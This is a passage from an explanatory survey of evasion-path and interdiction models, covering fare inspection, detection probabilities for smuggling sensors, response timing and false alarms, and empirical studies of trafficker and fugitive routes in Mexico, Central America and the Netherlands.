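Doubling the fine to €100 would raise the limit to €5.66 with the same number of inspectors. *Incentive-compatible public transportation fares with random inspection* (2022) cites the economist Gary Becker's argument that very high fines are attractive because they save on enforcement. Correa and colleagues take the fine as given, since the law usually sets it.

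A passenger who has been fined cannot be fined again on the same trip, because the fine includes a ticket for the rest of it. It can therefore help to change route after being fined. In Correa and colleagues' example, inspectors check the first link half the time. The passenger can then take a fast link, where an inspector is always present, or a slow link, which has no inspector but takes extra time worth €1. The fine is €2. Sticking to either route costs €2 on average. A passenger who plans to take the slow link but switches to the fast one after being fined pays €2 half the time and €1 the other half, or €1.50 on average. Correa and colleagues prove that sticking to the best single route never costs more than 4/3 as much as adapting, the ratio in this example, even if inspections on different links are not independent.

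The adaptive passenger's best route is also easier to compute. From any point along it, the rest of the route is the best way to finish, so a version of Dijkstra's algorithm works. This property doesn't hold for a passenger who sticks to one route, because the fine already risked affects how much the remaining risk matters.

Correa and colleagues tested their method on the complete Dutch railway and Amsterdam metro networks. With fixed fares and passengers who stick to one route, its inspection plans earned on average 98 per cent of a theoretical maximum on the metro and 95 per cent on the railway. An earlier model for German motorway tolls added up the inspection probabilities along a route, the same shortcut that made RANGER overestimate its protection in Mumbai. The new plans earned about 7 per cent more than that model's plans on the metro, and over 20 per cent more in some cases, but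 only 1 to 2 per cent more on the railway. The maps, fares and travel times were realistic, but privacy rules ruled out using passenger data, so the researchers drew the trips at random. The percentages compare methods and do not estimate what either operator would earn.

Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, compared uniformed and plain-clothes ticket inspectors using 178,686 inspections in 2025 on the buses of PostAuto, Switzerland's largest regional operator. Inspectors found about 0.6 fare evaders per hour on average. After adjusting for differences between lines, times and earlier inspections, Wallimann and colleagues estimate that uniformed inspectors found 0.156 fewer per hour than those in plain clothes, a difference of about 26 per cent of the average. Only about 7 per cent of the observations involved uniforms. PostAuto did not assign them at random, so the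 estimate depends on the adjustment having captured the reasons planners chose uniforms or plain clothes.

The lower count with uniformed inspectors could mean that passengers who see the uniform buy a ticket, or that they wait for the next bus. The operator gains a fare only in the first case. Wallimann and colleagues recommend plain clothes in 91.8 per cent of the situations they studied, but they measure evaders found per hour, which leaves out the tickets that visible inspectors persuade people to buy.

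## How reliable are the detection probabilities, and does detection lead to capture?

The models in the previous sections need a detection probability for every arc. According to *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010), these probabilities are hard to compute. Planners estimate them from sensor physics, field tests, expert judgement and records of past seizures, all of which can be badly wrong. Even a correct detection probability is not the same as the probability of an arrest.

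### Where the numbers come from

A detection probability is usually a product of several others. According to *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies*, the chance of catching someone who carries radioactive material depends on whether a scanner is present, whether it detects the source, and whether the inspection that follows finds it. If these chances are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, officers catch the smuggler with probability 0.648, well below the scanner's own detection rate of 0.9.

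In drug searches, customs officers also decide which vehicles to scan. If they scan 40 per cent of trucks and the machine finds 90 per cent of the drugs in the trucks it scans, the detection probability for the arc is 0.36. The scanning rate can be hard to find out. GAO (2025), the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the border agency reports how often its large scanners are available. The border agency is also supposed to inspect every high-risk truck and container, but it has not clearly defined "high risk".

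Physics simulations can estimate the scanner's part of the product. *Network deployment of radiation detectors with physics-based detection probability calculations* (2011) describes a smuggling model whose scenarios, like Nehme's, include the material and its shielding. A radiation-transport program, which simulates how radiation travels from a source to a detector, estimates the chance of detection under specific conditions, including the cargo and the time available for the scan. The network model uses these estimates to give each detector a separate probability for each kind of load.

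Simulating every possible load takes too much computing. Thoreson and Schneider, in *Efficient calculation of detection probabilities*, describe two common shortcuts: simulating a few loads in detail and treating them as typical, or simulating many loads crudely. Both introduce errors into the network model. These errors matter because the model has helped guide national decisions on where to put detectors. It was already doing so when the US government paid $1.9 million to expand it, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Improving Detection of Nuclear Smuggling Goal of Computer Model of Mechanical Engineers* (2007).

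Field tests measure the detector directly, but small tests give imprecise estimates. If a detector finds 18 of 20 test loads, the best estimate of its detection probability is 0.9, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. The chance that the detector misses a load could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent.

Neither physics nor tests can supply the chance of a lucky discovery on an arc without a sensor, so estimates of it depend heavily on judgement. *Modeling most likely pathways for smuggling radioactive and special nuclear materials* (2010) describes PATRIOT, a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that includes both planned and "serendipitous" chances of detection on a worldwide transport network.

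Seizure records count only the attempts that failed. Ten seizures on a road could mean that half of 20 attempts were caught or a tenth of 100, and the road would be five times as dangerous for a smuggler in the first case. Border statistics have the same problem. GAO describes a rate that divides the number of people apprehended by the total of those apprehended and the "got aways". Suppose 120 people cross, and agents arrest 60, see another 20 get away, and never learn of the remaining 40. The published rate would be 60/80, or 75 per cent, although agents detected only 67 per cent of those who crossed and arrested only 50 per cent.

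A second rate includes an estimate of the people nobody saw. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, describes one way to estimate them, the repeated-trials model. If all the people whom agents catch and send back try again, the share caught again equals the chance of arrest on each attempt. The method underestimates that chance if some people give up. For example, if the true chance is 0.5 and one person in five goes home for good, the method gives 0.4. The US government's version assumed that agents catch every family that crosses unlawfully, and GAO reports that the government later published how much this assumption affected the results.

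A defender can also learn the probabilities while operating the sensors. *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi, 2025) models a defender who chooses which way to point each sensor without knowing how well the sensors work. After each intrusion, the defender counts how many times the intruder passed through a watched place and how many of those passes set off a sensor, updates the estimate, and solves the game again. If all sensors are equally good, every pass helps to estimate the same number, so the defender need not try every arrangement. The defender's average loss from not knowing the true number shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The defender must find out each intruder's path afterwards, even when no sensor detected the intruder, and this information is usually missing outside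 a guarded building with good records.

### When detectors miss the same attackers

The product rule assumes that detectors miss independently. If two detectors each catch half of all attackers and their misses are independent, an attacker gets past both with probability 0.25. If they miss the same attackers, the probability is 0.5 and the second detector adds nothing. If each catches exactly the attackers the other misses, the probability is 0. Testing the detectors separately cannot distinguish these cases, because each detector catches half of the attackers in all three.

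For two detectors that each miss with probability $m$, and whose misses have correlation $\rho$, the chance of getting past both is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

Misses are correlated when they have a common cause. Suppose half of all loads are easy to detect, with a chance of 0.8 at every detector, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.2. Each detector alone would catch half of all loads, but a load that got past the first detector is probably a hard one and will probably get past the next.

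| Detectors on the route | Escape if misses are independent | Escape with easy and hard loads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

With five detectors, a model that assumes independence understates the smuggler's chance of evading detection by a factor of five. The National Research Council's *Performance Metrics for the Global Nuclear Detection Architecture* (2013) uses the formula for independent detectors to calculate that eight sensors, each with a detection chance of 0.2, are enough to detect a threat 80 per cent of the time. If all eight missed the same threats, the figure would stay at 20 per cent.

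The planner can correct this by treating easy and hard loads as separate scenarios. Once the kind of load is fixed, the misses in the example are independent, so the product rule works within each scenario, and averaging over the scenarios gives the right-hand column. Calculating detection probabilities for each load therefore refines the numbers and also removes one cause of correlation. Nehme's method merges smugglers with different shielding into one average smuggler. This is still safe at a single border, where each route meets only one detector, but on a route with several detectors it would bring the error back.

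Sensors may still fail together for other reasons, such as bad weather, a power cut or a fault in software they all share. In their 2026 work on placing and pointing cameras, Bhargav and colleagues justify treating detections as independent on the grounds that the sensors stand far apart or work on different principles. Distance makes it less likely that fog will affect several sensors at once, but a load that is hard to detect at one border is just as hard for the same type of detector to find at the next.

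If sensors tend to miss the same attackers, a model that treats their misses as independent overvalues a second sensor on a route that already has one. With five visible sensors, one on every arc of the example network, the model gives an escape probability of 0.30. If two sensors on the same detour always miss the same attackers, the escape probability on the route through A stays at 0.405, which the defender could have achieved with three sensors.

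### Planning with wrong estimates

An error in the probability for a single arc can change the best position for a sensor. With one visible sensor on the example network, the defender guards the route through A, which leaves the attacker an escape probability of 0.76 through B. If the chance of passing the arc from B to T is really 0.90 rather than 0.80, the route through B has an escape probability of 0.855, and the defender should guard it instead.

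| Position of the sensor | Estimate right | Estimate wrong | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route through A | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Route through B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A robust plan does best in the worst case the planner considers possible. Here it puts the sensor on the route through B. This is 0.05 worse than the plan based on the estimate if the estimate was right and 0.045 better if it was wrong, so a planner who trusts the estimate would not choose it. With two sensors, the planner can put one on each detour, which is best in both cases.

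If $U$ is the set of arc probabilities the planner considers possible, the robust problem is

$$\min_X \; \max_{p \in U} \; \max_r \; E(r, X; p)$$

*Robust Network Enhancement* (2026) notes that uncertainty makes interdiction problems harder because it adds another layer of optimisation. In the basic evasion-path model, the extra layer disappears if the planner gives each arc its own range of evasion probabilities. Raising any arc's evasion probability can only help the attacker, so the worst case is the top of every range, and the planner solves the ordinary problem with those numbers. The result is pessimistic, since the errors are unlikely to all favour the attacker at once.

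The probabilities of the scenarios may also be wrong. In an example from the National Research Council, an agency has ten sensors for two zones, each with a 0.2 chance of detecting a smuggler who enters its zone. The agency estimates from intelligence that smugglers will choose zone A 30 per cent of the time. The best plan for that estimate puts three sensors in A and seven in B and detects 70 per cent of smugglers. If the smugglers know the plan and all go through A, it detects only 49 per cent. Putting five sensors in each zone detects 67 per cent whichever zone the smugglers choose.

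The uncertainty is much larger on a real map. In *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026) studied cocaine routes through Central America, using a network of 156 places and official estimates of the volume passing through 22 regions. They used the older type of model, which looks for ways to reduce the quantity getting through. Because nobody knows which routes exist or how much each carries, they generated 2,560 possible networks, kept the 230 that best matched the regional figures, and calculated where to intervene in each.

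With a small budget, the best places to intervene differed greatly between networks, but the plans became more alike as the budget grew. The variation at small budgets is a problem for planners because the first few interventions reduce the flow most but also depend most on the unknown map. Gupta and colleagues then looked for a single plan that minimises the largest remaining flow in any of the 230 networks. Some places appeared in the plans repeatedly across networks and budgets, which makes them the safest choices.

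Gupta and colleagues describe the robust plan as near-optimal at low budgets because its result lies between the best and worst results of plans tailored to each network. This is a loose test, since a plan could pass it and still do much worse than the tailored plan on many individual networks. At higher budgets, the robust plan does measurably worse than the tailored ones. The networks they kept could also differ from the regional figures by as much as 50 per cent on average, and those figures come from incomplete records of successful interdictions.

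### Detection in time

Admiral Kurt Tidd, then head of US Southern Command, told a Senate committee that American forces could intercept only about 25 per cent of the drug-trafficking voyages they knew about, as HSToday's *SOUTHCOM Commander* reports. In a model where detection means defeat, the smugglers on all of those voyages would have lost.

Specialists in physical protection, who design security for places such as nuclear plants, measure success differently. The textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* defines the probability of interruption as the chance that the guards receive an alarm while there is still enough time for them to respond. An alarm requires both detection and a message that reaches the guards, so for a single sensor

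$$P(\text{interruption}) = P(\text{detection}) \times P(\text{communication}) \times P(\text{response in time})$$

This formula is part of Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), a method from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It is simple enough to run on a hand-held calculator, and *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* provides versions for two models.

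With several sensors, the analyst works backwards from the end of the attacker's task. In a training example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the guards need 100 seconds to respond. The intruder's last step, climbing the fence on the way out, takes 10 seconds, and crossing the open ground before it takes 30. An alarm at the start of that crossing leaves the guards only 40 seconds, which is too few. The analyst keeps adding earlier steps until the total reaches 100 seconds, and that place on the route is the critical detection point. Sensors beyond it do not count towards interruption.

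Suppose an attacker passes four sensors with 12, 8, 4 and 1 minutes left, and the sensors detect with probability 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. At least one sensor detects the attacker with probability 0.996. If the guards need five minutes, only the first two sensors can alert them in time, so the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.58.

The time left after detection can change which route an attacker prefers. Suppose one road to the target has a sensor at a gate that detects 90% of attackers 3 minutes before they arrive, and another has a sensor on a hill that detects 50% of attackers 10 minutes before they arrive. Assume that guards who arrive in time always capture the attacker. If the guards need more than 3 minutes but less than 10, the attacker is better off taking the road with the gate, because detection there comes too late for capture.

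| Road | Detection | Time left | Capture if response takes 5 minutes | Capture if response takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.9 | 3 minutes | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hill | 0.5 | 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a five-minute response, an attacker who wants to avoid detection takes the hill road and is captured half the time. One who wants to avoid capture takes the gate road and always reaches the target, despite setting off the alarm nine times out of ten. A model that counts only detection predicts the hill road for this second attacker and gives an escape probability of 0.5 instead of 1.

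The defender's best investment changes too. A perfect sensor at the gate would achieve nothing. A faster response, or a barrier behind the gate that delays the attacker by more than two minutes, would make the gate road the worse route for the attacker and push them onto the hill, where the chance of capture is 0.5. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes delay, the purpose of such barriers, as a way to increase the time an adversary's task takes.

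Real times vary, so the cut-off is less sharp. If the difference between the time left and the response time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two minutes, guards reach the gate road in time on 16 per cent of alarms and the hill road on 99 per cent. The chance of capture is then 0.14 on the gate road and 0.50 on the hill road, so the gate road is still better for the attacker.

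A route planner can include timing by making a copy of each place for every possible number of minutes left before the attacker finishes, much as models with moving patrols make a copy for every minute. Each arc keeps its usual length while more time remains than the guards need to respond, and has length zero after that, because detection no longer matters. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the route with the lowest chance of a timely alarm.

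The same race takes place in computer security. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) counts an attack as prevented only if the time to detect it plus the time to stop it is less than the time to harm. If harm occurs at an average rate of 0.02 per second, detection at 0.10 per second, and both times follow exponential distributions, the defender prevents

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.02}\; e^{-0.02\,m}$$

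of attacks, where $m$ is the number of seconds needed to stop an attack after detecting it. With no delay this is 83 per cent, and with a delay of 30 seconds it is 46 per cent. Even instant detection would raise the second figure only to 55 per cent.

### False alarms

A sensor's detection probability also depends on the defender's settings. Most sensors sound an alarm when a reading passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more attackers but also stops more innocent people. Suppose readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for innocent vehicles and 2 for smugglers. A crossing handles 1,000 innocent vehicles a day, and each alarm takes an officer 15 minutes to resolve.

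| Alarm threshold | Smugglers detected | Innocent vehicles stopped per day | Officer hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 159 | 40 |
| 1.64 | 64% | 50 | 13 |
| 2.33 | 37% | 10 | 2.5 |

The detection probability that the network model takes as given therefore depends partly on decisions about staff and queues. Lin and colleagues' cap on false alarms also limits the number of sensors. If the chance of at least one false alarm anywhere in the network must stay below 20 per cent, and false alarms are independent, the defender can use only four sensors with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, but 22 with a 1 per cent rate.

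When attackers are rare, almost every alarm is false. The National Research Council gives the example of a sensor that detects 99 per cent of threats and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless loads, where one load in 100,000 is a threat. Ten million inspections would produce 99 correct alarms and 499,995 false ones, so 0.02 per cent of alarms would be real.

Running everything that set off the first check through a second, equally good one would cut the false alarms to about 25,000 and still find 98 of the 100 threats, again assuming the two checks are independent. According to MarineLink, the roughly 1,300 radiation monitors that screen cargo and mail entering the United States give alarms for harmless goods that are naturally slightly radioactive, and an officer has to resolve each alarm. A second monitor of the same kind would react to the same goods, so the second check has to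 work differently.

False alarms also slow the response to real ones. *Spatial Queueing Analysis of an Interdiction System to Protect Cities* (Atkinson and Wein, 2008) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to model the protection of a city from a nuclear attack. In the simplest such model, a single team spends an average of 20 minutes on each alarm and ignores any that come in while it is busy. If false alarms arrive at random once an hour on average, the team misses a quarter of real alarms, and at two an hour it misses 40 per cent. Lowering the sensor's threshold increases false alarms, so it can reduce captures even as it increases detections.

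Screening delays innocent travellers. CBRNE Central reports that new operating settings for the American monitors freed more than 88 officers for other work, worth over $10 million a year, and that 70 per cent of the sites using them reported safety improvements from less congestion and better traffic flow.

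## Do real evaders take the routes the models predict?

A model can compute the attacker's best route exactly and still be wrong about the route people take. Its predictions are hard to check because evaders try not to be noticed, and police and customs officers mostly know about the ones they caught.

### Records of the people who were caught

Dutch police catch a suspect for only 32 per cent of reported crimes, according to van Droffelaar, Kwakkel and colleagues (2025) in *The Effect of Models of Fugitive Behavior on Police Interception Strategies*. They warn that a model fitted to police records would suffer from survivorship bias, because it would learn the routes of suspects who were caught.

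Suppose 100 smugglers cross a region, 60 by the main road and 40 by back roads. Officers catch half of those on the main road and a tenth of those on the back roads. Their records show 30 arrests on the main road and 4 on the back roads, so 88 per cent of the known smugglers used the main road, compared with 60 per cent of all smugglers. This selection bias is especially a problem for evasion-path models, because the better a route is for the attacker, the smaller the share of its users who appear in the records. If the officers responded by moving more patrols to the main road, they would catch even more people there, and next year's records would appear to support the decision.

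To correct the records, planners would need both catch rates, which are hard to estimate. Changes over time are easier to interpret. If arrests on the back roads rise from 4 to 6 and officers there are working as before, traffic has probably risen by about half, whatever the catch rate is.

### Crackdowns in Mexico

*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) used changes of this kind to test a route model. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón, of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), began a military and police campaign against drug traffickers. Mexican mayors appoint the local police chief, and PAN mayors were more likely than others to ask the federal government for help, so a PAN victory often led to a crackdown.

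Governments don't choose the sites of crackdowns at random, so the effects of crackdowns are hard to measure. Dell therefore looked at municipal elections that the PAN won or lost by no more than five percentage points, where chance probably decided much of the outcome. The main results use 152 municipalities with such elections in 2007 and 2008, and a second set extends to 2010. Municipalities where the PAN narrowly won did not differ significantly from those where it narrowly lost in any of 25 characteristics, such as population, income and distance from the United States.

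Crackdowns made the municipalities themselves much more violent. Those with a new PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 people than those where the PAN had just lost. In over 85 per cent of Mexico's drug-related killings, traffickers killed other traffickers, and Dell's evidence suggests that rival gangs were trying to take territory from gangs that crackdowns had weakened.

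To find out where the traffic went, Dell built a network of Mexico's roads. In the model, each municipality known to grow opium poppies or cannabis, or to have a major drug laboratory, sends one unit of drugs to the United States by the shortest route to a border crossing or port, which Dell finds with Dijkstra's algorithm. When a narrowly elected PAN mayor takes office, Dell closes that municipality to traffickers in the model and recomputes the routes. Mayors took office at different times, so a municipality could gain or lose a predicted route because of a close vote somewhere else.

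Dell did not use changes in seizures to compute these routes, so they can serve as a check. The test compares each municipality with itself over time:

$$y_{mst} = \beta R_{mst} + \delta_m + \psi_{st} + \varepsilon_{mst}$$

Here $y$ is the outcome in municipality $m$ of state $s$ in month $t$, and $R$ is 1 if the model predicts a route through the municipality that month and 0 if not. The term $\delta_m$ accounts for anything permanent about the municipality, including how good its police are at finding drugs. The term $\psi_{st}$ accounts for anything that affected the whole state that month, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Dell left out municipalities that had close elections themselves or that produced drugs.

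| Monthly chance of | Baseline | After gaining a predicted route |
|---|---|---|
| A seizure of Mexican-produced drugs | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| A drug-related homicide | 4.8% | 6.2% |

The value of the drugs seized rose by about 18 per cent, but this figure is less reliable than the ones in the table because it depends on the currency. Dell took the logarithm of the dollar value and entered zero for months without a seizure, so much of the increase comes from months that went from no seizure to one. Valuing the drugs in pesos, at 12 to the dollar, would have given about 23 per cent. The rise in the chance of a seizure, from 5.4 to 7 per cent, does not depend on the currency.

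### Could something else explain the seizures?

Federal forces sent to a PAN municipality might also have searched neighboring towns, which would raise seizures there without any change in traffic. Dell repeated the analysis without the 307 municipalities that border a municipality the PAN narrowly won, and the effect on seizures was almost the same. A simpler prediction, that traffic moves into whichever municipalities border a crackdown, did not explain seizures or killings, so the road network adds information about where traffickers go.

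Police along the new routes might also have started searching harder. If so, they should have seized more cocaine too, but cocaine seizures did not rise significantly when a municipality gained a predicted route for Mexican drugs. Cocaine provides a test because it tends to travel on different roads, since it comes from South America and usually enters Mexico by small boat on the Pacific coast.

Finally, Dell assigned imaginary crackdowns to randomly chosen municipalities, matching the real number each month, and recomputed the routes. Only six of the 1,000 placebo networks showed a statistically significant effect on seizures. The real effect was more than three standard deviations above the placebo average.

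The link between predicted routes and the value of seizures is no longer statistically significant when the elections up to 2010 are included. The link with homicides also loses significance when municipalities bordering a crackdown are left out, and the estimated rise in the monthly chance of a homicide falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.6.

### When traffickers get in each other's way

The second version of the model adds congestion. If many traffickers use the same border crossing, hiding places may run out, rivals may clash and police may pay more attention. Dell adds a cost at each land crossing:

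$$\phi\left(\frac{\text{drug traffic}}{\text{commercial lanes}}\right)^{\delta}$$

For ports, the model uses container capacity instead of lanes. Dell estimated $\phi$ and $\delta$ from seizures between December 2006 and July 2007, before any of the new mayors took office. The estimated $\delta$ is above 1, so doubling traffic more than doubles the cost.

Each trafficker now chooses the cheapest route given what everyone else is doing. In equilibrium, all the routes traffickers use from the same origin cost the same, and no unused route from there is cheaper. Crowding makes these routes equally good, whereas a defender with a hidden sensor does so on purpose.

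This version predicts seizures about as well as the simple one. Gaining a predicted route raises the monthly chance of a seizure by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in the simple version, and the value of seizures by about 15 per cent. It does better for homicides, raising the monthly chance of one by 1.7 percentage points, and this increase remains significant when the bordering municipalities are excluded.

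A checkpoint can also help traffickers by reducing congestion. Each trafficker ignores the crowding he causes for others, so slowing one popular road can spread the traffic out and leave traffickers better off overall. This effect, known as Braess's paradox, applies to 15 per cent of the road links in Dell's network.

Dell then turned the model into a leader-follower game in which the government chooses 25 links and triples the cost of using them, roughly the estimated effect of a PAN victory. This raises the traffickers' total costs by 17 per cent. The best 25 links to target differ from the 25 busiest because the value of blocking a road depends on the detours around it, as in the example network.

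### The shortest route or the least detectable?

Dell's study is good evidence that traffickers change routes when a road becomes harder to use, and that a computer can predict roughly where they go. It is much weaker evidence that they minimise detection, because the model doesn't assign roads a detection probability. Its traffickers minimise distance, or distance and congestion, and avoid towns with a crackdown.

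If every kilometre carried the same chance of detection, the shortest route would also be the one least likely to be detected, because each extra kilometre would add the same risk. Dell similarly suggests that the risk of losing a shipment grows with time on the road. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data whether traffickers are minimising detection or trying to save fuel and avoid soldiers and gang wars. To find out, they would need pairs of routes on which the two aims conflict, such as a short road with many checkpoints and a long one with few, and a reliable estimate of the risk on each.

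Dell also did not estimate what share of the drugs moved to other routes, stayed on the old roads or never left the farm, because she judged that this would require untenable assumptions about how much each place grows and how much of it police seize.

*NAFTA and drug-related violence in Mexico* (Hidalgo, Hornung and Selaya, 2025), a newer study, hints that the chance of inspection matters. It also used Dijkstra's algorithm, to connect every land crossing into the United States with places where the authorities had found drugs before 1994, the year the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect. The number of loaded trucks crossing the border soon almost doubled while inspection rates fell, which made it easier to hide drugs in legal cargo.

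Drug-related homicides rose by 2.1 more per 100,000 people in municipalities on the predicted routes than in other municipalities, an increase equal to 26 per cent of the earlier average. The rise occurred only on routes to crossings with a lot of trade. It was larger where traffickers had few alternative roads, which is where controlling a road is worth most. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the calculation using maize-growing areas as the starting points and found no increase along those routes.

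The evidence is indirect because the researchers observed killings, not shipments, and the study has no equivalent of placing a sensor. Still, traffickers who cared only about distance would have had no reason to prefer a busy crossing to a quiet one at the same distance.

### Cocaine through Central America

Cocaine routes have also shifted by much greater distances. In the early 1980s most cocaine reached the United States by sea through the Caribbean. After American interdiction there, Colombian traffickers turned to Mexico. Hidalgo and colleagues cite intelligence estimates that the share entering through Mexico rose from almost nothing in the mid-1980s to 70 per cent in 1995. Anti-drug campaigns in Mexico and the eastern Caribbean later made Central America the preferred corridor.

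*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates what happened next using NarcoLogic, an agent-based model in which many separate decision-makers follow simple rules and the overall pattern emerges from their choices. The model covers the early 2000s to 2014 in monthly steps.

The simulation has three kinds of agent. Two competing trafficking organisations decide which places in Central America to use. Local transporters in those places buy cocaine and pass it on to transporters further north. In the standard version, a single interdiction agent, representing all police and military forces, chooses up to 125 links to patrol each month. If a shipment travels on a patrolled link, this agent seizes all of it.

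Unlike the attacker in the basic evasion-path model, these traffickers can't see the patrols. They learn from seizures. Each transporter estimates the risk on a link as

$$\text{perceived risk} = \frac{I + 2}{t + 2.5}$$

where $I$ is the number of seizures so far and $t$ the number of months of experience. (This is the standard setting, in which old months count as much as recent ones.) A transporter with no experience puts the risk at 0.8. After ten months without a seizure the estimate is down to 0.16, and a seizure in the eleventh month raises it to 0.22. A higher perceived risk makes the link more expensive to use.

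The traffickers weigh this risk against profit. A long direct shipment earns more because it involves fewer middlemen, but its risk of interception rises with distance. If an organisation's monthly losses exceed what it will tolerate, it opens new places and moves shipments away from the dangerous ones. Otherwise, it closes its riskiest places and concentrates the traffic in the others.

The interdiction agent also learns, returning to links where it has made large seizures until the seizures shrink. Magliocca and colleagues assume that budgets depend on success, so the agent gains capacity when it seizes more than its target of 30 per cent of the cocaine and loses capacity when it seizes less.

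In the simulation, traffickers first ship directly to the northern countries. Seizures then push them towards shorter and less profitable hops, so activity spreads south into Costa Rica and Panama. Traffic in a new area is concentrated in a few places at first and later splits among many small ones.

### How well does the simulation fit?

Magliocca and colleagues compared the simulation with the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, the US government's record of estimated cocaine movements. The simulated southward shift matched the historical one. Simulated volumes were broadly consistent with recorded volumes in seven of the eight regions they examined, and the match in timing was statistically significant in five.

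The researchers tuned the model to some of the same data, which makes the match weaker evidence for the model. At least three of the five regions with a significant match were among those they used for tuning. The total amount of cocaine entering the network also comes from the database, so the model does not predict the growth in traffic.

Comparing the model with a version that had no trafficking organisations is more informative. In that version, each transporter could judge only the links next to it, and no cocaine reached remote areas such as Gracias a Dios in Honduras, where the database recorded large flows. This supports the assumption that someone plans routes using knowledge of the whole network. Dell's results in Mexico are compatible with this, since the best predictions came from assuming many small traffickers who each planned a complete route, rather than a few large organisations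 planning for all their members.

In the simulation, more interdiction led to more cocaine seized and smaller shipments, but it didn't reduce the number of places in use. Raising interdiction above the standard level didn't significantly increase the total value of the cocaine seized. Magliocca and colleagues conclude that trafficking is as widespread as it is because of interdiction. But the spread is partly an assumption, because the model includes a rule that losses lead traffickers to open new places. The evidence for the rule is that the simulated spread roughly matches the real one in place and time.

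The database has a selection bias. It contains only the movements that government agencies noticed, and some of the recorded shift to the south could reflect a change in where the agencies were looking. Magliocca and colleagues acknowledge that the data are biased and incomplete, and use them because no better data exist.

### Trucks and weigh stations

Overloaded trucks offer a test with less of this bias, because scales built into the road can weigh every truck that passes, including those no officer stops. *The Avoidance of Weigh Stations in Virginia by Overweight Trucks* (Virginia Transportation Research Council, 1992) studied roads that drivers used to bypass two weigh stations on Interstate 81. On these roads, 11 per cent of trucks were overweight near one station and 14 per cent near the other.

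The figures show that overloaded trucks used the bypass roads, but not that they did so to avoid the scales. A truck carrying gravel to a nearby building site might have taken the same road anyway. A better test is to change the enforcement and see whether the trucks switch routes.

In 1990, researchers in Kentucky studied three possible bypass routes around a weigh station on Interstate 65. They measured traffic for three weeks, and officers enforced the weight limits on the bypasses during the second week. Trucks on the bypasses were heavier on average than those on the Interstate, but avoiding the station was not the main reason, and the researchers found no sign that many drivers changed route when the officers arrived. In Oregon, drivers who had been avoiding a weigh station on Interstate 5 should have returned to the Interstate when the station closed for a long period, but traffic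 counts showed no such shift.

This conflicts with the studies of drivers bypassing stations that Bogyrbayeva and Kwon cite, so the field evidence is mixed. Both results could hold if drivers accept only short detours, since overloaded trucks would then avoid only the stations with a convenient side road nearby. A planner who assumes that every overloaded truck will try to avoid stations may buy stations to cover detours that few drivers take.

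### Simulated getaways

There is almost no evidence for testing models of how suspects drive away from a crime. Van Droffelaar and colleagues write that no empirical data on fugitives' routes exist, so they asked how much it matters if police plan for the wrong kind of fugitive.

They built two models on a theory from criminology that people make decisions in either a "cool" or a "hot" state. A cool fugitive has prepared the escape and avoids cameras. A hot one is under stress and prefers wide, fast roads. Both take the route that seems quickest after adding a penalty for each obstacle:

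| Obstacle or road | Cool fugitive | Hot fugitive |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30 seconds | none |
| Traffic light | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Roundabout | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Tunnel | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Bridge | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Number of lanes, speed limit | no effect | wide or fast roads seem up to 20% shorter each, narrow or slow ones 20% longer |

With these numbers, a cool fugitive makes a detour of 25 seconds to avoid a camera but not one of 35 seconds. The models of overloaded trucks include the same trade-off between risk and distance, but here the amount of extra travel time that avoiding a camera is worth is fixed in advance. The order and approximate size of the penalties come from interviews with experts, whose experience may come largely from fugitives who were caught.

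The cool fugitives also take a wrong turn at 2 or 5 per cent of junctions, depending on the version, and the hot ones at 5 or 10 per cent. In a third model, the random walk, the fugitive picks a road at random at each junction and turns back only at dead ends. Many theoretical studies use this model because it is simple.

For each version, the researchers generated 1,000 routes on three road networks. In Utrecht, a Dutch city with an old centre, the fugitive tries to reach the motorway. In Winterswijk, a rural Dutch town, the fugitive tries to cross the German border, and in Manhattan, to get off the island. A search algorithm then chose police positions to intercept as many routes as possible, counting a route as intercepted only if the police arrived before the fugitive. The researchers tested each set of positions against the routes from the other models.

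The penalty for planning with the wrong model depended on the roads:

- In Utrecht, many roads out of the centre are about equally attractive, and the cool and hot fugitives chose different ones. Positions computed for one kind of fugitive generally did badly against the other.
- In Winterswijk, few roads lead to the border. One unit near the centre could intercept many routes whatever the fugitive's state of mind, so it mattered little which model the police used.
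- In Manhattan, most routes converged on the big roads along the rivers, which have fewer lights and cameras. Positions there worked against most versions. The exception was the hot fugitive with 10 per cent wrong turns, who wandered all over the grid.

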